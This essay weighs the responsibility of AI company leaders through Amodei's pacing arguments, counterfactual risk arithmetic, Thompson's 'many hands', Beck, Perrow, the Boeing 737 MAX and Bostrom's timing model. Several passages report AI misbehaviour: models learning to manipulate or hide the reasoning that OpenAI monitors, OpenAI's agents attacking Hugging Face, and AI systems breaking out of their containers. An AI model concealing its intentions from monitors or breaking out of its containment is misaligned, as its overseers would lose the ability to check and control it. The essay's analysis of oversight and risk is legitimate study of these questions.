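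Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI poorly understands what it has built. The company checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. It tries not to reward or punish the content of this reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. The models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company often has to supervise those messages. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything out.

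He sees defence as the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. People will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent protection against threats such as engineered pathogens. He adds that companies must not let this become "an excuse for recklessness". It could become one, because the same argument applies to each new generation of models. A model strong enough to defend against the last generation is another threat to defend against if its developers have failed to align it.

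Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common while companies still lack shared safety standards that auditors or governments can enforce. He says he does not think greatly accelerating research towards recursive self-improvement is the right collective choice. OpenAI still directs its research towards this goal, because he thinks the field is going there anyway and a company cannot otherwise stay at the frontier.

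### Leaders on their own power

Amodei has also said that people like him have too much power. In November 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. In his September essay he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and he lists time for public debate as one benefit of pacing.

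In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies are themselves a risk, though he ranked them below the Chinese Communist Party and some other governments. The companies own huge data centres, know best how to use the most capable models, and in some cases have daily contact with many millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate. He thought their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny. In his June essay, he warns that AI makes it easier for "a range of dangerous actors" to seize power by surprise, since a small group with capable machines would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

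Chief executives rarely volunteer this, and it counts in his favour as evidence that he knows the danger. It also makes his defence harder. If AI companies are a risk, founding another one adds to that risk, and the good influence of a careful company has to make up for it.

### The arithmetic of joining

In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic's founders believed they could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. This is a counterfactual claim, because it compares the actual world with one that never happened.

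Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 12 per cent without a careful company and 10 per cent with one, because rivals copy its safety methods. With about 8 billion people alive, the founders' decision to take part reduces expected deaths by 160 million. On this reasoning, building something that might kill everyone does not count against the founders, because someone else would have built a worse version.

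The 10 per cent figure leaves out speed, however. A new competitor makes the others hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Suppose that each year lost adds three percentage points to the risk. If the company's entry brings dangerous systems forward by a year, the chance of catastrophe is 10 + 3 = 13 per cent, and the founders should have stayed out. Let *b* be the points that better safety practices take off the risk, *c* the points that each lost year adds, and *t* the number of years by which the company speeds up the field. Joining lowers the risk only if *b* is greater than *c* × *t*. With *b* at 2 and *c* at 3, *t* has to be less than two thirds of a year, or eight months.

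Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension", because the leading company has the most influence on the others but also "accelerates the field". His argument for pacing makes the tension worse, because if gaining a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, losing that time would greatly increase it. If two extra years would halve the 12 per cent risk, each year is worth three points, as above. If one year would halve it, each year is worth six points, and the company does more harm than good once it has sped up the field by more than four months.

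Nobody knows how much Anthropic has sped up the field, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much its latest voluntary steps might slow it. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop later ones. By Lifland's central estimate, following this rule throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A six-week delay to one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimates are very uncertain, but if Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by months, steps of this size fall far short of making up for it.

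The founders also had a third option. They could have built a company that stayed six months behind the leaders, published its safety methods and put less pressure on everyone else. If the risk would be 9 per cent with such a company and 10 per cent with one that leads, then leading is the wrong choice, even though it is better than not founding the company. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can raise standards without leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top, and that this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

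### When every company reasons this way

Several companies can make the counterfactual argument at once, and all of them can be right about their own contribution even if together they make things worse. For example, three equally careful companies might each have a safety method that the others lack and would copy.

| Number of companies in the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 3 per cent |
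| One | 7 per cent |
| Two | 12 per cent |
| Three | 10 per cent |

If no company races, AI develops slowly and the risk is 3 per cent. Any two companies are enough to start a race at full speed, which raises the risk to 12 per cent. A third cannot make the race any faster, but its safety method lowers the risk to 10 per cent. Each of the three can therefore truthfully say that leaving on its own would raise the risk to 12 per cent. Yet together they have raised it from 3 per cent to 10, and they can undo that only by leaving or slowing down together. This is why Amodei's second step matters more to his defence than the first.

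The founders in this example judge their own effect correctly, but real founders may not, since people who start a company because they distrust the existing ones are likely to overrate their own care. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust it with safety, and Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each group could argue that it would do better than the people before it, and four companies are now racing where there was once mainly one.

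### Testing the defence

Outsiders cannot observe a world without Anthropic, but they can check parts of the premise. They can see whether rivals adopted a practice after Anthropic did, whether they gave anything up for it, and whether they kept it when it became inconvenient. They can also ask rivals whether an Anthropic release made them release their own models sooner. Amodei's best evidence so far is his account of what recruits told other companies. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision.

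The claim about authoritarian powers is easier to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that its advantage was growing. If that is still roughly right, American companies have some room to slow down together. Amodei agrees that they have some room. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that no slowdown within the democracies could therefore be enough without an agreement with China.

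Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince it. The race to the top is also hard to refute from inside Anthropic, because rivals copying the company would show that the strategy works, while rivals ignoring it would seem to make a careful company more necessary. It should still count against the strategy if rivals adopted only the practices that required no sacrifice, or if Anthropic loosened its own rules to keep up. Critics say Anthropic did the latter when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

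The defence also permits a great deal. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the problem with George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist. If only the outcome matters, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's convictions as just one more thing to trade off. The AI case has a further difficulty, because George's reluctance would slow the work down, whereas an AI company has to work as hard as its rivals to stay ahead.

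Taken alone, the counterfactual argument would justify a careful company in doing almost anything a rival was about to do, as long as it did it slightly better. If a competitor would release a model with a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing one with an 11 per cent chance counts as an improvement. Amodei does set limits beyond this. He says it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" to let AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. That limit will matter most if a rival crosses it first, because the argument that justified founding Anthropic would then be a reason for Anthropic to cross it too.

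## The view that competition and organisation are to blame

The charge of recklessness and the defence against it both assume that a leader's conscience makes a large difference. Many people who study industrial disasters doubt this, because they think markets and large organisations push careful and careless leaders into much the same decisions. In the earlier example of three equally careful AI companies, each could truthfully say that things would get worse if it alone left, yet together they more than tripled the risk. Formal models of technology races give similar results. Something like this can also happen inside a single organisation, where the work passes through many people and rules.

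### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called one version of this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and acted knowingly and freely. In a large organisation, there may be no one who both knows about a fault and has the power to fix it. Blaming the whole organisation does not help much, because it treats an engineer who objected the same as the manager who overruled her.

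Thompson (2017) discusses the BP oil spill in *Designing Responsibility*. In April 2010 a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. BP's managers had let engineers use riskier pipes than the company's standards allowed. Halliburton had cemented the well using a procedure with known flaws, and Transocean, which operated the rig, had skipped a certification that might have caught the faults. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. Thompson thinks that investigators can usually find more responsible individuals than people expect, but that the blame these individuals deserve for their own mistakes adds up to much less than the damage.

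### Organised irresponsibility

In *Gegengifte* (1988; in English *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck described an "organised irresponsibility" in which each institution follows its own rules and can therefore deny responsibility for the risk. For example, scientists recommend a limit for a pollutant, a ministry adopts it and each factory stays below it, but nobody has to answer for the total amount that people breathe in.

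One of Beck's cases was a lead crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Flecks of lead and arsenic fell on the town, and residents could see the dust coming out of the chimneys. But three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, and the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. The law required proof that a particular polluter had caused a particular harm, so each factory was less likely to be convicted because the others were polluting too.

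This argument works best for harms that accumulate from many sources. Investigators might trace a cyberattack to one company's AI model, but they could hardly say which company caused the race that left everyone too little time to test such models.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. In such a system, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

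Perrow's main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed the operators only that the valve had received the signal to close. They concluded the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. Perrow replied that nobody could have understood the plant's condition from what the operators could see.

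Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers, whose crews run complex and dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents. Good organisation evidently helps more than Perrow allowed. His theory also excuses leaders less than it seems to, because it clears the operators of blame but not the people who decided to build the plant.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) gives the most thorough account of how these mechanisms can work together. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, so it put larger engines on an aircraft first certified in 1967. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose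 down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than twenty times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157.

People at Boeing had noticed the main dangers years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether one failed sensor could trigger the system. After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer raised concerns about repeated activation, but colleagues decided a redesign was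 unnecessary.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, did much of its checking through authorised representatives, Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. The engineer who asked about the sensor was one of them.

| Who | What they knew or approved | What they did not know or do |
|---|---|---|
| At least four authorised representatives | Knew the result of the 2012 test | Apparently never told the FAA |
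| Michael Teal, chief project engineer | Approved a more powerful MCAS in March 2016 | Did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or about the 2012 test |
| Keith Leverkuhn, head of the 737 MAX programme | Approved the same change | Did not know about the 2012 test, or that Boeing was asking to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
| Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot | Asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual, hours after the change | Did not tell most pilots that MCAS existed |
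| FAA officials | Agreed to take it out | Did not learn of the change until after the first crash |

Teal told the committee's staff that he had relied on the engineers' advice. He was responsible for the design, but the engineers reported to other managers. He said that none of them worked for him, and yet they all did. This is an almost pure case of Thompson's problem, since the people who knew about the test were not the ones who could have acted on it.

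The case also fits Beck's account. Boeing said it had no duty to give the FAA the internal documents recording the test, and both organisations suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Perrow's theory fits less well. The pilots did face a confusing mass of alarms, as the operators at Three Mile Island had, but a single failed sensor started the sequence, and an engineer had asked about that possibility.

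Money explains much of the rest of Boeing's conduct. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Counting the aircraft Southwest had options to buy, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

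The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in language harsh on Boeing, but the evidence on who knew what comes largely from Boeing's documents and interviews with Teal and Leverkuhn. The courts also had difficulty placing the blame. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors also charged Forkner, who ranked well below Teal and Leverkuhn, but a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

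### Whom experts hold responsible for AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

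The experts scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as combining the obligation to address a risk, the ability to do so and a causal role in the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treated as one type. The public mostly got 2 or 3, though the experts considered the public and AI users the most vulnerable.

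Competition between developers was one of the 24 risks, and it tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at about 7 per cent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts seem to think that modest changes could greatly reduce the risk from competition. However, the study did not specify the precautions, so different experts may have imagined different ones.

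Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Most of the sample (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America. Another weakness is that the responsibility scores combine who could act with who should, and disagreements about the scores are largely about values, so more data would not settle them.

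The scores also concern types of organisation and their responsibility for reducing future risks, so they do not show whether a particular chief executive is to blame for anything. But they are evidence against a simple version of the structural view, because the experts took competition very seriously and still gave developers some of the highest scores. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can disappear into an "accountability sink". They also think competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, so the two groups with the most responsibility may fail together.

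### The leaders' part in the arrangements

Leaders help create these arrangements. Boeing's managers agreed to the Southwest contract, and the heads of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Thompson argues that people who know a structure is faulty and have the power to change it, but don't, are responsible for the harm that follows. He does not accept ignorance as an excuse when an executive should have expected mistakes of that general kind. Any competent manager knows that strong pressure to finish quickly makes safety mistakes more likely. Before approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Teal could also have asked how many sensors it used.

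Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If it excused one person, it would excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. He would count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same. This does not refute Amodei's argument for taking part, which depends on whether Anthropic lowers the overall risk. But if an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the company could not escape responsibility by pointing out that OpenAI would soon have released something similar.

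Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individuals are not fully responsible for what they do together. There is also a little evidence that people in high positions do not feel powerless. Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, questioned 12 decision-makers in universities, government, business and civil society, and most felt able to change their own organisations. But the sample is tiny, and people may overrate their own influence.

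Defenders of the structural view can reply that responsibility for an organisation's structure is also spread among many people. The structure often comes from decisions made over decades, and some of the people who made them have left. A company also cannot redesign its market. Boeing could have refused the clause in the Southwest contract, but it could not have made Airbus slow down.

The point about markets is good and applies to AI, but the point about history mostly does not, because the main AI companies are young and their founders still lead them. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk cannot blame predecessors for how their companies decide who sees a worrying test result or who can delay a release. They have much less control over the competition, though each chose to enter it.

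### Changing the rules

If the structural view is even partly right, replacing a leader with a more conscientious one will often achieve little. A new chief engineer at Boeing would have had the same deadline and might have received the same incomplete information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure instead argued for a duty to disclose results such as those of the 2012 test. Under such a rule, the FAA could have learned of the danger without relying on a Boeing employee to speak up.

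For AI, Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, legal liability, compulsory insurance and transparency, so that companies pay for risks that the public now bears. An insurer could charge a careless developer more, which would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. The experts did not assess whether any of these measures would work. Liability is also limited because a company can lose no more than it owns, and the worst disasters would leave nobody to bring a claim.

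Thompson wants organisations to appoint particular people to look for structural faults and get them corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people who know an organisation well usually depend on it or have friends there. One partial solution is to separate conflicting jobs. The agency that regulated BP's drilling was also meant to promote it, and after the spill the government split the agency into three.

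The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised face the same conflict. Boeing's authorised representatives had full access, but Boeing employed them, and in a 2016 company survey 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure". Anthropic's evaluators are outsiders and free to publish, which is a real improvement. However, publication does not stop a release, so the question in the title of Rosenbacke and colleagues' paper, *Who Can Say No?*, remains open.

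Perrow thought that better rules would be enough for some technologies but not others. He wanted to keep improving aircraft, whose operators can learn from each crash, and to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Frontier AI belongs in the same group as aircraft only if people would survive its worst accidents and could learn from them.

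## The views that reject the charge

Whether people would survive the worst AI accident is an urgent question only if AI can cause harm on that scale. Many academics and campaigners doubt that it can, so they reject the charge of recklessness and think company heads who warn of extinction are exaggerating their own importance. Others also reject the charge but agree that AI is enormously powerful. They defend the leaders' conduct because they think slowing AI down would be the greater wrong.

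### Superintelligence talk as a bid for power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, put the sceptical case in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that leaders who warn that their own product may end humanity make themselves look indispensable. They become "reluctant guardians", a role that conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. The story also helps with investors, who may not expect normal profits from a company that is building humanity's last invention. Each company can also point to a less careful rival as a reason to hurry.

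He is most concerned about the harms such talk leaves out. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices tell workers where to walk and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, spend their days looking at child abuse and other violence so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Governments could deal with these harms now through labour law, limits on surveillance and outside audits.

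So O'Sullivan does not acquit the leaders. He accuses them of using a hypothetical catastrophe to avoid answering for harm they are already doing.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, makes some of the same points in *Artificial Power* (2025) but concentrates on the market. It argues that a few companies control the computing power, data and skilled staff that large AI systems need, and that employers and governments use these systems on people who cannot refuse. But it calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", because the companies were losing money on every new user and their products often failed at basic tasks.

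In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. A program that predicts a protein's shape has little in common with one that plays chess or one that writes text, and she thinks the shared label mainly helps to sell them.

### The "missing quadrant"

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have also long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, but they expect much more of the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared it with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

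*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out their latest position. It sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow such changes down. Many AI chief executives take only AI's power seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, and therefore see slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. Others take only the obstacles seriously, and want technology to fit existing professions and rules. The missing quadrant is the few people who take both seriously.

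Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An AI chief executive might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic might answer that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years, rather than from discovering drugs. They agree with the sceptic but think the next question is how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure how close it is to automating AI research. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers rejected. AI has made rapid progress on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended research.

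Kapoor and colleagues disagree with O'Sullivan and AI Now about both the technology and the leaders' motives. O'Sullivan thinks the leaders have a strategy for gaining power, while Kapoor and colleagues think the leaders misunderstand how societies change. AI Now wants the public to reject the industry's whole course, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect broad benefits and complain about people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The three agree mainly that people outside the companies can shape the outcome much more than the leaders' warnings suggest.

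### The sceptics and the events of 2026

AI Now's description of systems that fail at basic tasks is out of date, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. AI Now may still be right that investors have overvalued the companies, but this has little to do with the danger, since a company that loses money on every user can still release a harmful model. Bender's point about the label doesn't change much either, because the system broke into Hugging Face regardless of what people call it.

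In *Big AI to humanity*, Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, tries to separate what has happened from what people imagine. He calls the usual disaster scenarios the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He criticises a newspaper article that asked readers to imagine AI systems breaking out of their containers and designing an unstoppable virus, but he accepts that AI systems are already breaking out.

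O'Sullivan could reply that a break-in has an identifiable victim and an identifiable company behind it, so the law can deal with it without any theory of superintelligence. That is a good answer for incidents of this size, but not for the largest disasters.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The American election campaign of 2026 offers similar evidence. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC7 San Francisco, people in both parties were worried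 about farmland, water and electricity bills in the same weeks that warnings about extinction were loudest.

O'Sullivan is more concerned with governments than with public opinion. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, and Britain's AI taskforce, which focused on extreme risks. The taskforce is a fair example, but the executive order is a weaker one because President Trump had revoked it almost a year before the essay appeared.

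O'Sullivan also expects warnings of catastrophe to bring the companies "minimal regulation", but the events of 2026 mostly contradict him. Amodei, one of the most vocal in giving such warnings, has asked for compulsory testing, while Trump has used his disbelief in them as a reason to leave the industry alone. O'Sullivan's defenders could cite Karpf's observation that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, but this changes the complaint from too little regulation to the wrong kind.

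Leaders can also have considerable power even if superintelligence never arrives. In a column republished by The Star as *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), Gautam Mukunda gives the example of the British East India Company, which had an army of some 260,000 men. It won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and raised them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, in which at least a million people died. It needed no new technology to do this. AI companies have no such army, but executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended a recent G7 summit, where Mukunda says they were treated like peers. O'Sullivan and AI Now would probably welcome the comparison, because it gives them a reason to fear the companies even if the technology disappoints.

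The main difficulty for Kapoor and colleagues is that obstacles do not slow everyone equally. A hospital needs trials, approval and trained staff before it can use a new treatment, while a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers needs none of these. Harm could therefore arrive long before most of the benefits. Their answer is to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want safety to depend on every developer aligning its models successfully. But it takes time to secure hospitals and water systems, and slowing the development of the most advanced models is one way to get that time. They acknowledge that slowing change can be valuable, as long as preserving the status quo does not become the goal.

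Dismissing AI altogether has a political downside. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the left has persuaded itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore, and has ceded the debate about its future to the right. If so, the people most likely to defend warehouse workers will have little say over the systems that replace those workers.

### What the sceptics would ask of a leader

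If O'Sullivan is right, a responsible chief executive would spend less time on predictions and more on finding out what the company's products do to people now. The head of a company that sells software to set the pace of work in warehouses, for example, would want to know how many workers are injured at that pace, would slow the software down even if customers complained, and would let workers audit it. A leader who did not know the injury rate would fail the first part of the test, even if they could discuss extinction at length.

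If Kapoor and colleagues are right, companies also have a duty to help strengthen the rest of society's defences. Before releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws, a company would give the people who maintain important software time and help to fix those flaws. Aligning the model would not be enough, because another company's model would soon have the same abilities.

O'Sullivan also suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment, and that countries might agree to limit the most dangerous research. Stuart Russell wants much the same for the opposite reason, so people who disagree completely about superintelligence can support some of the same laws.

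### Trump's case for winning

Of those who argue for speed, Trump has the most power to act on it. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not describe any. He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC7 San Francisco). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies also dismissed the companies' concerns, calling them overblown or self-serving. O'Sullivan also thinks the warnings are self-serving, but concludes that governments should regulate the companies more.

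Trump was firmer by the end of the month. In a speech on 29 September, he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and said that there would be no second place in the race with China (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also signed a voluntary accord with the companies that day.

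These statements are hard to reconcile. A technology that decides which country "wins" must give its owner extraordinary power over everyone else, and it would be surprising if something that powerful could not go badly wrong. Trump gave no reason to think it couldn't. Some of what the "negative forces" feared had already happened at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before his speech.

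The argument about China is stronger than Trump makes it sound. Slowing down might let a less careful or more repressive government develop the same technology first. That risk is smaller if the American lead is large. Trump said on 29 September that "we're leading by a lot", which supports Amodei's view that American companies have some room to slow down together. Trump could answer that leads disappear quickly and that nobody knows exactly how large this one is.

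Coxon hopes that Chinese developers, who face the same technical problems, will also decide to slow down. The American and Chinese governments had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further: "Why would I want to do anything?" A leader who expects a rival government to refuse should at least find out whether it would. If he turns down cooperation because his country is ahead, he cannot also blame China for the race.

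### Deaths caused by delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of AI, has since made a careful argument for developing it quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient may die before the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

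Cancer, for example, kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that AI would lead to a complete cure, and that slowing AI down for a year would delay the cure by a year. Another 10 million people would then die of cancer. If the delay also lowered the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by an eighth of a percentage point, it would save 10 million lives on average, as many as it lost.

How much the chance falls depends partly on how high it was to begin with. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, it lowers a high chance by more percentage points than a low one.

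| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Cancer deaths the delay causes | Fewer deaths if we |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.8 million | 10 million | go ahead |
| 1 per cent | 8 million | 10 million | go ahead |
| 1.25 per cent | 10 million | 10 million | do either |
| 10 per cent | 80 million | 10 million | wait |

Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should therefore see the delay as a terrible waste of life, while someone who agrees with Hubinger should want the delay, even if both care equally about cancer patients.

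The assumption that the cure arrives a year late is also doubtful. If clinical trials are the main obstacle, as the sceptic in Kapoor and colleagues' example says, a year's delay in AI might hold up the cure by only three months. The deaths caused by the delay would fall to 2.5 million, and waiting would be better at any risk above about 0.3 per cent. Developers could also keep working on specialised medical systems while slowing work on the most general ones.

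A pause might last much longer than intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on investors' confidence. If a pause destroyed that confidence, investment would be hard to bring back and progress would depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. If the cure came ten years late, and safety research also stalled so that the risk still fell by only a tenth, the delay would lead to 100 million more deaths. Waiting would then be better only if the risk was above 12.5 per cent. This is the strongest case against a pause, but it is a weaker argument against pacing.

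### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence at once then gives people more years on average than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

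The 97 per cent figure sounds absurd because it is based on an average, which obscures the most likely outcome. In 97 cases out of 100 everyone would die immediately, and the average lifespan would rise only because people in the other three cases lived for so long. Few people would accept such a bet for themselves. Bostrom knows this, and in later versions of the model he gives less weight to the extra centuries.

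Most critics of the companies also don't want a permanent ban on superintelligence, so his results on timing matter more. In the basic model, if the risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the work instead halves the risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If the risk is 5 per cent and the work removes a tenth of it each year, it is best to launch immediately.

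But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths next year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Real death rates are lower at first because most people are not yet old. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, his formula supports some delay only if the risk is above about 19 per cent. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent. At a risk of ten per cent, the published model therefore implies launching at once, while the corrected one implies waiting a few years.

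In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers, because his general point, that waiting leads to deaths, does not depend on them. He also leaves out future generations, though he says a complete judgement would have to include them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends leaving them out, arguing that possible future people should not outweigh everyone alive today. That is a respectable position in ethics, but many people who care little about distant generations still want their own children to outlive them. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and says he was shocked that it came from Bostrom.

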